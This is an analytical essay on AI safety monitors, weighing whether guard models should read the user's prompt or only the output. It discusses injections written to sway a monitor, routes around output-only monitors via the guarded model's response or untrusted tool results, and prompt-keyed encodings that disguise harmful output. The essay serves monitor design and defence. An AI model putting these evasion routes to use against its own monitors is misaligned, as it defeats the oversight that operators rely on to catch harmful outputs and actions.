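# Hiding the Prompt from AI Safety Monitors: What It Protects and What It Costs

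## What a safety monitor reads and how its mistakes are counted

A safety monitor is a model or program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and decides whether to allow, flag or block them. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use monitors because safety training sometimes fails. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The most common monitors for chat systems are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

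A guard model and the model it protects are both language models, so a well-written prompt can mislead either of them. Some developers have therefore hidden the prompt from the guard model and had it judge the answer alone. But whether an answer is harmful often depends on what the user asked, so a guard model without the prompt can't always judge it reliably.

### Where a monitor sits and what it reads

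In a chat system, a monitor can read the prompt before the model answers, check the answer as the model writes it, or check the finished text. Large providers combine several of these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes classifiers that run during generation and can stop an unsafe answer, real-time scans that block unsafe outputs in certain conversations, and automated checks for patterns across conversations that would not be visible at any single moment.

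An agent runs commands, changes files and opens web pages as well as writing text, so its monitor checks actions after the agent chooses them and before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's programming agent. A classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do real damage, so a human doesn't have to click "approve" each time. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that this check would become the default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

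Wherever the monitor sits, its designer has to decide what text to give it. The main choices are the prompt only, the output only, the whole exchange (prompt and response), and a selected part of the context.

A prompt-only monitor can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it cannot detect whether the model would have refused anyway. It can also need little extra compute, because it reads the same text as the guarded model and can reuse computations the model already performs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built monitors of this kind partly for that reason in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

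An output-only monitor reads only the model's response, which is usually a small part of the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai service and found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average output about 600. An output-only monitor would read about 3% of the text in an exchange with those lengths. An exchange monitor reads all of the text, including the user's entire prompt, and uses more computation to do so.

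The selected view is most common in agents. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues). It does not receive the agent's own prose, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, or the results that tools return, where hostile text tends to enter. Anthropic has since added some facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar component in Google's browser. It reads only metadata about the agent's proposed action, and no unfiltered web content, so that it "cannot be poisoned directly from the web".

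The text hidden from these agent monitors is different from the text hidden from an output-only chat monitor. In a chat, the user is the possible attacker, so the user's prompt is hidden. With an agent, the attacker is more often whoever wrote the web page or file, and the monitor checks the agent's action against the user's request. Claude Code's classifier would lose its main evidence if Anthropic hid the user's messages from it.

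### A leaflet and a lock

Two cases show what a monitor loses when it cannot see the prompt. In the first, a user pastes in a hateful leaflet in a foreign language and asks for an English translation. The output is a page of hateful English text, with nothing to mark it as someone else's words. Only the prompt shows that the leaflet already existed, that the user asked for a translation, and perhaps that the user moderates a forum or is preparing evidence for a court. If the user had asked the model to write a new leaflet, the output could have been identical. An output-only monitor must give both outputs the same verdict, so it cannot block the new leaflet without also blocking the translation.

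In the other case, a user asks how lock-picking works, and the model explains in general terms, as a hobby book would, how the pins inside a lock keep it from turning and how a picker gets around them. The output shows the subject and the level of detail, but not whether the user has just taken up the hobby or has written that a former partner changed the locks and is away until Sunday.

Hiding the prompt can lead a monitor to block harmless text or to allow harmful text. The leaflet looks worse without its prompt, so the likely mistake is to block something harmless. The lock answer looks better without a prompt like the one about the former partner, so the likely mistake is to let something harmful through. Seeing the prompt does not always settle the question, because a propagandist may also need a translation and a burglar can claim to be a hobbyist.

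### How hostile text reaches a monitor

An injection against a monitor is text written to change the monitor's verdict and placed where the monitor will read it. Unlike a jailbreak, which targets the model that answers, an injection targets the model that checks, though one passage can attempt both. Developers have known about this problem for as long as they have released guard models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on one of the first such models, ends its list of limitations with a warning that prompt injection could alter or bypass what the model is meant to do.

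Hostile text can reach a monitor in two ways. The user can write an injection directly in the prompt, where a monitor that reads the prompt will see it. The user can also ask the model to repeat a hostile passage, or lead it to write one, so that the monitor reads the passage in the model's response.

Hiding the prompt stops an attacker from addressing the monitor directly, but the attacker can still reach it through the guarded model's output. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who can manipulate only the prompt and has no direct access to the response. That is a fair description of a chat service, but the response depends on the prompt, so a user who controls the prompt has considerable indirect influence over what the monitor reads. For such an attack to work, however, the guarded model has to reproduce the hostile text, and it may refuse or garble it.

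Claude Code's classifier has the same gap because it never reads the tool results that the agent reads. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection in those results that hijacks the agent might also get past the classifier, so it runs a separate probe that scans tool results before the agent reads them.

### Why early filters hid the prompt

It would be natural to suppose that the first output-only filters were defences against injection. Mostly they were not.

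In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) proposed a very simple filter. They put the model's response into a fixed question asking whether the text was harmful, then gave that question to another copy of the same model or to a different one. The filter did not receive the user's prompt. They argue that this design is convenient because it needs no extra training, no processing of the prompt and no repeated generation. They do not give resistance to injection as a reason.

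By contrast, Llama Guard, which followed in December 2023, is one model trained to do two tasks, labelling the user's messages and labelling the AI's responses. In the second task, it judges the response within the conversation that produced it. Inan and colleagues pointed out that users generally ask for information while the AI provides it, and that the moderation tools then available did not treat these as separate risks.

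AutoDefense (March 2024) makes the injection argument explicitly when it explains that it leaves out the original prompt because it "might contain jailbreak content that can trick LLMs". A small group of language-model agents reads only the response and guesses the prompt behind it before reaching a verdict. Without a defence, a set of jailbreaks drew harmful answers from GPT-3.5 about 56% of the time. The three-agent version reduced this to about 8%.

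In the same experiments, Zeng and colleagues also ran Llama Guard on these attacks, once with the response alone and once with the prompt and response together. With the response alone, 29% of the attacks got through, compared with 21% when the prompt was added. This result counts against the design, because the prompt helped the guard model even though every prompt contained jailbreak text. But the jailbreak targeted GPT-3.5 and wasn't written to fool Llama Guard, so the comparison shows something about the value of context but very little about injection.

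Anthropic's 2025 system used two monitors, one that read only the input and one that read only the output. Sharma and colleagues justify the output monitor by saying that output filtering stopped many of the jailbreaks then in circulation. They cite *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), in which Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan acknowledge that harm can depend on the prompt but study only text that is harmful whatever the prompt. This evidence leaves out the cases in which hiding the prompt does damage, such as the leaflet and the lock.

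The output monitor also gave a new score after every token and could stop an answer partway through, so users did not have to wait for a check of the complete text. But it did not see the prompt, so it might be unable to interpret an answer written in a code that the prompt had set up. Its designers therefore trained the input monitor to block prompts that set up such codes. Neither monitor read the prompt and the response together. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange monitor.

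### Counting the mistakes

A monitor makes a mistake when it lets a harmful item through, which is a miss, or flags a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Research papers usually call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Many also report recall, also called the true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

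Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much without the other. Phute and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter and caught 96% of the harmful answers that Llama 2 itself had written. The filter also flagged 42% of the harmless ones, and in that setting it could flag even an answer about opening a spreadsheet. Asking the filter whether the text was harmful after showing it the text, instead of before, cut the false alarm rate to 9%.

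Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to their red-teamers, people paid to try to defeat it, was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. For the later version, they capped false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. On one set of everyday multi-turn conversations, for example, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most half a percentage point over the unguarded system. The later version added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on live traffic.

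Claude Code's monitor makes the same trade-off in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, has a false alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions and a miss rate of 6.6% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A slower stage then reconsiders the flagged actions, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and a true rate of 10% or 28% would be compatible with it.

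Even when a monitor's false alarm rate is low, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose a monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2% reads 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It would correctly flag 90 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 198 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

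The monitor raises 288 flags, and 90 of them are right. The share of flags that are right is the monitor's precision, here 31%. More than two flags in three land on people who did nothing wrong, simply because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and 2% of a very large group is still a large group. If *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

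precision = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Precision thus depends as much on how common harmful exchanges are as on the monitor. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 98%. With 10 harmful exchanges in 10,000 instead of 100, its precision would be about 4%. Real traffic is probably closer to the second case. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in their estimate of running costs that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of traffic. For 90% precision in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

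Many papers sum up a monitor's performance in one number, the area under its precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so the number does not depend on any particular one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that guesses at random scores roughly the harmful share of the test set. Inan and colleagues report 0.953 for Llama Guard on responses from their own test set, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. About half of the responses in their data were unsafe, so random guessing would have scored a little over 0.5. These scores are useful for comparing the two tools on that set, but 0.953 does not predict Llama Guard's precision on traffic where one exchange in a hundred is harmful.

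The area under the curve also counts performance at thresholds that no operator would use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred a measure limited to false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at the low end of that range decides whether a monitor is fit for a live service. False alarm rates also matter when comparing an output-only monitor with an exchange monitor. Llama Guard let through 21% of attacks when it read the prompt and 29% when it did not. The prompt may have helped it tell harmful answers from harmless ones, or may only have made it more likely to flag any exchange. Distinguishing these explanations requires the false alarm rates of both versions, measured on the same harmless exchanges.

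## A simple model of when hiding the prompt pays

An ideal monitor makes the best possible use of everything it reads. An ideal exchange monitor does at least as well as an ideal output-only monitor on any mix of traffic, because it can always ignore the prompt. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general form of this in the early 1950s, in his work on comparing experiments. If someone can produce one body of evidence from another by discarding part of it or adding noise, the fuller body is at least as good for every decision, however bad each possible mistake would be. Hiding the prompt is one case of this, because it discards part of the exchange.

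So the case for hiding the prompt depends on real monitors falling short of ideal ones. The more the prompt would help an ideal monitor, the further short real monitors must fall for hiding it to be worthwhile.

### What an ideal monitor loses

Let *Y* be 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *P* be the prompt and *R* the response. Suppose the monitor gives a probability of harm instead of a flat verdict, and is scored by logarithmic loss, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true value of *Y*. The loss is one bit if the monitor gives each value 50%, about 0.01 bits if it gives the true value 99%, and about 6.6 bits if it gives the true value 1%.

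On average an ideal output-only monitor pays H(*Y* | *R*), the conditional entropy of *Y* given *R*, which measures how much uncertainty about harm remains after reading the response. An ideal exchange monitor pays H(*Y* | *P*, *R*), the uncertainty that remains after reading both. The cost of hiding the prompt is the difference:

I(*Y*; *P* | *R*) = H(*Y* | *R*) − H(*Y* | *P*, *R*).

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between harm and the prompt, given the response. It is never negative, and it is zero when the prompt provides no information about harm beyond what is already in the response.

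The hateful leaflet can illustrate the model with some invented numbers. Of 1,000 exchanges, 900 are plainly harmless and 100 end in the same leaflet text. In 75 of those 100, the user asked for a translation, which is harmless here. In the other 25, the user asked for a new leaflet, which is harmful. An output-only monitor sees the same text each time, so the best it can do is assign a 25% probability of harm. Its average penalty on leaflets is −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75, or about 0.81 bits. The exchange monitor's penalty is zero because the prompt shows which request was made. Leaflets make up a tenth of the traffic, so I(*Y*; *P* | *R*) is about 0.08 bits per exchange.

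Mistakes are easier to interpret than bits. The output-only monitor makes the fewest mistakes by letting all 100 leaflets through, which gives 25 mistakes in 1,000 exchanges. The exchange monitor makes none, so seeing the prompt raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) relate information to accuracy for monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its prompt. They prove that the extra text raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by between 0 and √(2I), where I is the conditional mutual information in natural-logarithm units. The same argument works when the prompt is the extra text. For the leaflets, the upper bound is about 34 percentage points, more than ten times the true gain, so the bound is mostly useful for showing that a prompt that adds no information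 adds no accuracy.

The reverse does not hold, because a prompt can carry information without changing any verdict. Suppose the prompts only divided the 100 leaflets into 50 with a 10% chance of harm and 50 with a 40% chance. A monitor designed to make the fewest mistakes would still let them all through. An operator who thought a miss twice as bad as a false alarm would flag anything above a one-in-three chance of harm, and would need the prompts to know which 50 to flag.

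This leaves some freedom in how to measure the loss. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) require that processing the quantity to be predicted must not increase the measured benefit of extra evidence. If that quantity has three or more possible values, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. With two values, such as harmful and harmless, other measures also meet it, including the gain in accuracy.

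### Why a trained monitor can lose by seeing more

The ideal monitor is safe because it can ignore the prompt whenever the prompt would mislead it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this condition "optional ignorance". They measure information relative to the set of predictors that an observer can use. Extra input never hurts on average if, for every prediction a predictor in the set makes, the set also contains a predictor that makes the same prediction regardless of the extra input. They note that many machine-learning models meet this condition because training can set the weights on an input to zero.

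But a deployed guard model is a single predictor, selected in training for how well it handled the training traffic. The possible models included ones that ignore the prompt, but if the prompts in that data were nearly always honest, training rewarded relying on them. A guard model built from an instruction-following language model may also simply obey a sentence in the prompt. The attacker arrives after training, when the weights no longer change. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the usable information in a single item, unlike the average, can be negative, meaning that the model would have done better on that item without the input. An attacker tries to send items like that.

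Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into an information gap, where the monitor cannot interpret what it reads, and elicitation error, where it can interpret the text but judges it badly. They expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, and they count monitors hijacked by prompt injection as examples of it. Let δ be the accuracy that the prompt would add for an ideal monitor. Let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the amounts by which a real exchange monitor and a real output-only monitor each fall short of an ideal monitor that sees the same text. The real exchange monitor's advantage in accuracy is then δ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀). In the leaflet case δ is 2.5 points, so showing the monitor the prompt lowers its accuracy if doing so increases its shortfall by more than 2.5 points.

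More information can also hurt a defender who isn't gullible. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which a player is worse off for knowing more, because the other players respond to that knowledge. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example. A defender can guess which of two equally likely states holds, or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between two moves. The defender loses 10 for a wrong guess, so an uninformed defender declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If an AI adviser tells the defender the true state, guessing correctly beats declining whatever the attacker does. The attacker foresees this and changes moves, and the defender gets only 2. The defender would therefore gain from a binding promise not to listen to the adviser. An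 output-only monitor works roughly like such a promise, since a company that announces one gives users no reason to write prompts to sway the monitor.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse how far such a promise should go when decision-makers such as search engines and banks rely on data that websites and borrowers can manipulate. The observed data are *x* = η + *m*βγ, where η is the quality the decision-maker cares about, γ is skill at gaming, *m* is how easy manipulation is, and β is the weight the published rule puts on *x*. More weight brings more gaming, which makes the data less informative. In their worked example, *m* is 1, and quality and gaming skill are uncorrelated and vary equally. A decision-maker who expects no gaming sets β at 1. One who keeps re-estimating β from the latest data settles at about 0.68. The best choice is to commit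 to about 0.59, even though the resulting data would justify 0.74.

If gaming skill averages zero, the expected error in this example is (1 − β)² + β⁴. This is 0.29 at the best weight, 0.32 at the re-estimated one, and 1 under either naive trust or ignoring the data completely. If manipulation were any easier than in the example, naive trust would produce a larger error than ignoring the data.

In this model, the best weight for the prompt is never zero, so a monitor that gave the prompt a small, fixed weight would beat one that never saw it. However, the designer of a guard model cannot set that weight exactly. They can train the model to rely less on prompts, but they cannot guarantee that the weight will hold against wording that nobody tried in training. Hiding the prompt can therefore be better if the practical alternative is a monitor that relies on it too much.

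### Fewer inputs, less to disguise

The discussion so far has treated the prompt as a tool for the attacker, but it is also evidence of what the attacker wants. A user who wants a harmful answer usually has to ask for it somehow, and may have to disguise the request if the monitor can read it. If the monitor reads only the response, the user doesn't have to hide the request from it.

Research on spam and malware filters has tested this worry by studying feature selection, the choice of which inputs, or features, a classifier uses. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of spam filter using between 5 and 1,000 words from a collection of Enron emails as features. They then simulated spammers who reworded their messages to get past the filters. The number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be higher when the spammers did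 this. A short word list is easy to evade because a spammer can replace a listed word with an unlisted synonym or a misspelling.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, looked for a way to keep the list of features short without making the filter easy to evade. The usual method picks the features that give the best accuracy. Theirs maximises accuracy plus a multiple of security, defined as the average number of changes a malicious item needs to get through. On a large set of real emails, the two kinds of filter did about equally well when nobody attacked. Under attack, with the false alarm rate at 1%, the security-aware filter always caught significantly more spam. Even so, an attacker who had only an imitation of the filter to practise on could almost always get through by changing up to 20 words. On malicious PDF files the advantage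 was less certain, and against an attacker who knew the classifier fully, few of the differences were statistically significant.

Other results are mixed. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) considers the opposite possibility, that fewer features might make evasion harder, and adjusts the measure of attack strength so that models with different numbers of features can be compared fairly. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, applied four reduction methods to five classifiers. All four reduced the attacks' effect on the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by a boundary. One method made a decision tree more vulnerable to attacks that added a fixed disturbance to the test data, and no method helped a random forest against every attack.

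Their mitigation score compares how far accuracy falls under attack before and after the reduction. A reduction that lowers accuracy even without an attack can therefore score well, because accuracy then has less room to fall. Suppose an exchange monitor's accuracy fell from 90% to 72% under attack and an output-only monitor's fell from 70% to 65%. Hiding the prompt would score 13 points, even though the output-only monitor would still be less accurate under attack.

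None of these experiments involved language models, and removing a prompt is a much larger change than removing a word from a list. But they do show that a monitor with fewer inputs is not necessarily harder to fool. The effect depends on what the attacker can do with the input. In the PDF experiment, attackers could easily add elements to a file but could not easily remove them. Zhang and colleagues found that the security-aware method mainly chose features that were more common in malicious files, and adding more of those does not make a file look innocent. By analogy, a monitor could use the prompt to raise its suspicion score but never to lower it. It would catch the user whose former partner changed the locks, and an attacker could not lower the score by adding text. But it would also keep blocking the translated leaflet, because only the prompt can show that the leaflet is harmless.

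Training can limit the damage an input can do without removing the input. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers to do as well as possible when an opponent deletes the most useful features of each item. In a synthetic test with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest, an ordinary classifier made more errors the more often that feature was missing, while the robust classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant. The robust classifier also held up better on handwritten digits with missing pixels and on spam with missing words. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) later reported better results on digits from training for average deletions instead of the worst ones, but that test deleted pixels at random, whereas an attacker would choose which to delete. A guard model trained to cope without the prompt would regain some of the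 ability to ignore it, which ordinary training takes away. But a hostile prompt is harder to cope with than a missing one, because it can contain instructions.

### The break-even rule

These considerations pull in both directions, and a little arithmetic shows where they balance. Suppose an exchange monitor misses a share *m*₁ of harmful exchanges when nobody attacks it. A share *a* of harmful exchanges carry an injection against the monitor, spread evenly over those it would have caught and those it would have missed. Each injection turns a catch into a miss with probability *q*. The monitor's total miss rate is then

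*M*₁ = *m*₁ + *aq*(1 − *m*₁).

An output-only monitor has a miss rate of *m*₀ without attacks. Injections can still reach it through the guarded model's response, and they succeed with probability *q*₀, so

*M*₀ = *m*₀ + *aq*₀(1 − *m*₀).

Setting the two equal gives the success rate at which the monitors miss equally often:

*q*\* = [*m*₀ − *m*₁ + *aq*₀(1 − *m*₀)] / [*a*(1 − *m*₁)].

Above *q*\*, the output-only monitor misses less.

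In this example, again with invented numbers, 100 out of 10,000 exchanges are harmful, and half of those carry an injection. The exchange monitor misses 10% of harmful exchanges when there is no attack, and the output-only monitor misses 25%.

| Success rate of injections in the prompt (*q*) | Misses, exchange monitor | Misses, output-only, *q*₀ = 0 | Misses, output-only, *q*₀ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
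| 0 | 10 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 1/2 | 32.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 55 | 25 | 32.5 |

If no injection gets through the output, the monitors perform equally well at *q* = 1/3. If a fifth of injections get through, that point rises to *q* = 1/2. If injections worked equally well by both routes, hiding the prompt could never help, because the gap *M*₀ − *M*₁ would be (*m*₀ − *m*₁)(1 − *aq*), which can't be negative while *m*₀ is larger than *m*₁.

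How common injections are matters as much as how well they work. With these miss rates and *q*₀ = 0, the exchange monitor misses less whenever fewer than one in six harmful exchanges carry an injection, even if every injection succeeds. But *a*, the share of harmful exchanges that carry an injection, can rise after the monitor is deployed. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models classification as a game in which one side publishes a classifier and the other adapts to it. Users who hear that injections work will write more of them. At *q* = 30% and *a* = 50%, the exchange monitor misses 23.5 harmful exchanges, slightly fewer than the monitor that doesn't see the prompt. If its weakness became known and every harmful prompt carried an injection, it would miss 37. The operator should use the value of *a* they expect after deployment, which may be well above the value in last month's logs.

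An injection can also make the monitor more suspicious, in which case *q* is effectively negative. Measuring *q* and *q*₀ requires attack tests on the particular monitor.

False alarms also matter. Suppose the exchange monitor flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless exchanges and the output-only monitor flags 2%. Hiding the prompt then adds 99 false alarms, raising the total from 99 to 198. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, hiding the prompt is worthwhile only when it prevents more than 99/*k* misses. This requires *q* to exceed 1/3 + 2.2/*k* when *q*₀ = 0, and 1/2 + 2.2/*k* when *q*₀ = 20%.

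| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (*k*) | *q* above which hiding pays, *q*₀ = 0 | *q* above which hiding pays, *q*₀ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | never |
| 5 | 77% | 94% |
| 10 | 55% | 72% |
| 100 | 36% | 52% |

For a monitor that guards against help with weapons, a miss might well be worse than a hundred false alarms, so the extra false alarms hardly affect the choice of whether to hide the prompt. They could decide it for a monitor that looks for rude language. False alarms also matter more when harm is rarer. If 10 exchanges in 10,000 were harmful instead of 100, and a miss were as bad as ten false alarms, hiding the prompt would not be worthwhile at any value of *q*.

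The example gives the output-only monitor an advantage by allowing it twice as many false alarms as the exchange monitor. An operator willing to accept 198 false alarms could also lower the exchange monitor's threshold. If that cut *m*₁ from 10% to 5%, the break-even point for misses with *q*₀ = 0 would rise from 33% to 42%.

### Outputs that only the prompt explains

Better training can lower *m*₀ only so far. For any response text *r*, let *p* be the share of exchanges ending in *r* that are harmful. An output-only monitor receives only *r*, so its error rate on those exchanges is at least *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the missing information is not in the text. Flagging some of the identical outputs at random would not help either. A monitor that flagged 40% of them would catch 40% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag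 40% of the harmless ones.

The leaflet is an accidental case of this, but an attacker can also create one deliberately by using the prompt to give innocent-looking text a second meaning. *LLM Censorship* (2023) shows that it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether a text is permissible or is a reversible transformation of an impermissible one.

An exchange monitor at least receives the key, though it may be unable to use it. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain everything in the plain text but are nearly useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. Anwar and colleagues would count this as an information gap. In their framework, a monitor has no such gap if it can predict the guarded model's outputs as well as that model can. Even so, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard kind of cryptographic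 assumption, that some harmful outputs will get past every efficient filter, including filters that read the prompt.

In the break-even rule, a disguised output has the same effect as an injection that gets through the response. Suppose one in ten of the harmful exchanges that the output-only monitor would otherwise catch has an output that can be decoded only with the prompt, and the exchange monitor can decode it. The output-only monitor's misses then rise from 25 to 32.5, and injections in the prompt must succeed half the time, instead of a third, before hiding the prompt reduces misses.

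## Moderation studies of text judged without its context

The break-even rule depends on how many more harmful items a monitor misses, and how many more harmless ones it flags, when it cannot see the prompt. The numbers used for both in the examples above were invented. The oldest measurements of something similar come from social media research. Since 2020, several groups have paid people to judge the same posts with and without the preceding message, usually called the parent, which plays roughly the role of the prompt.

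### The same post, labelled twice

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. One group of workers saw each comment alone, and a separate group also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged whether the comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The two groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine looked toxic only with the context and four only without it.

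A nine-to-four split is weak evidence about which way context shifts judgments, since 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. But the difference went the same way in a larger set, where workers judged 59 of 10,000 comments toxic when reading them alone and 151 of 10,000 others toxic when reading them with the parent comment.

A follow-up study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), compared judgments of the same 10,000 posts with and without context. The posts came from a public collection of online comments in which ten people had judged each post alone. For the study, five new people judged each post with its parent comment. A post's score was the share of its readers who called it toxic. When readers saw the parent comment, the score stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell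 for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. With each score rounded to a yes or no, 94.7% of posts kept their label and about 5% changed, much as in the first study.

Xenos and colleagues call the fall in toxicity consistent with the earlier result, but in that study toxicity had gone up with context. The fall is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups of readers differed in size. If every reader had a 3% chance of calling any post toxic, with or without context, about 23% of posts would still score lower with five readers than with ten, and about 14% would score higher, which is close to the reported pattern. The posts whose scores changed a lot are stronger evidence. One reply asked whether the other person was "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Seven in ten readers called it toxic on its own, but none did after reading the parent post, which complained that newcomers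 had ruined the environment in their own country and were coming to do it again.

On Twitter the effect was larger. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labeled the tweets without it. They called 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread, compared with 10% when the thread was shown. Much of the difference was swearing between friends, which looks like abuse out of context. The sample probably exaggerates the effect, because Menini and colleagues could retrieve only 38% of the abusive tweets in the original collection, compared with 55% of the others. The missing tweets may well include the worst abuse, deleted by users or taken down by Twitter.

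*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined why those labels changed. It found 1,070 flips in the Twitter data, 81% of them from toxic to harmless, and one of the three researchers read them all. This researcher judged that the context was needed in 55% of cases, that the workers had made a mistake in one round or the other in 31%, and that the tweet was unclear with or without context in 14%. This is only one person's reading, but it suggests that about 7% of the tweets depended on context, rather than the 13% whose labels changed. The other studies have no similar check, so ordinary disagreement between readers inflates their flip rates by an unknown amount.

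### Why a small average can hide a large loss

A flip rate of 5% is the wrong number for a designer to look at, because toxic comments are rare. In the first Wikipedia experiment, readers with context found 16 toxic comments among the 250. Readers without context had judged nine of those 16 harmless. If the labels given in context are correct, judging the comments alone produced a miss rate of 56%. The flip rate is much lower because it is calculated over all the comments, and over 200 of them were judged harmless either way.

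Random samples also contain little of the speech that depends most on context. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, went looking for it. They used a list of hateful words to collect 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments in which the parent or the reply contained one. Workers sorted each reply as hate, neutral or counterspeech, which is speech that challenges someone else's hate. Showing the parent changed 38.3% of the labels. Of the replies that readers recognised as hate once they saw the parent, 34% had looked neutral alone and 8% had looked like counterspeech. Of the replies that turned out to be counterspeech, 19% had looked like hate. (The paper's prose reads these percentages in the opposite direction, but the rows of its table add up to 100 only this way.)

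Three of the datasets contain enough detail to sort the flips into false positives and false negatives, the two kinds of mistake that matter for a monitor. In the table, labels given with context count as correct.

| Labels from | Posts | Labels that changed | Harmful posts missed without context | Harmless posts flagged without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5% | 56% (9 of 16) | 2% |
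| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13% | about 25% | about 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | 38% (about 21% for hate against everything else) | 43% | about 13% |

Careful people made these mistakes, so a better classifier might not avoid them. In the Twitter row, readers who saw tweets alone flagged 1,472 of them, and about 59% of those were harmless when read in their threads.

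Early classifiers hardly improved when researchers gave them the parent comment, which is odd given losses on this scale. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several designs and found no reliable gain. They measured how often each classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, where guessing scores 50%. The best result came from Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Pasting the parent in front of the comment raised its score from 79.3% to 81.9%, with a margin of error about as large as the gain. But each test had only about 30 toxic comments out of 2,000. An experiment that size could easily miss a useful improvement, so the result is weak evidence about whether context helps.

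Xenos and colleagues found that giving Perspective the parent post clearly reduced its error on posts where the two groups of readers had differed by at least 20 percentage points, although the error was still high. Across all 10,000 posts, the parent made no visible difference to the average error.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues saw the same thing across eight test sets when they compared classifiers that read only the target message with ones that encoded the conversation separately. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On seven of the sets, the best contextual classifier gained less than 0.03. The eighth contained only abusive Reddit posts that annotators had marked as needing context, and there F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.681. Because every post in that set was abusive, these scores correspond to catching about 39% and 52% of them, and the set cannot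 be used to measure false alarms.

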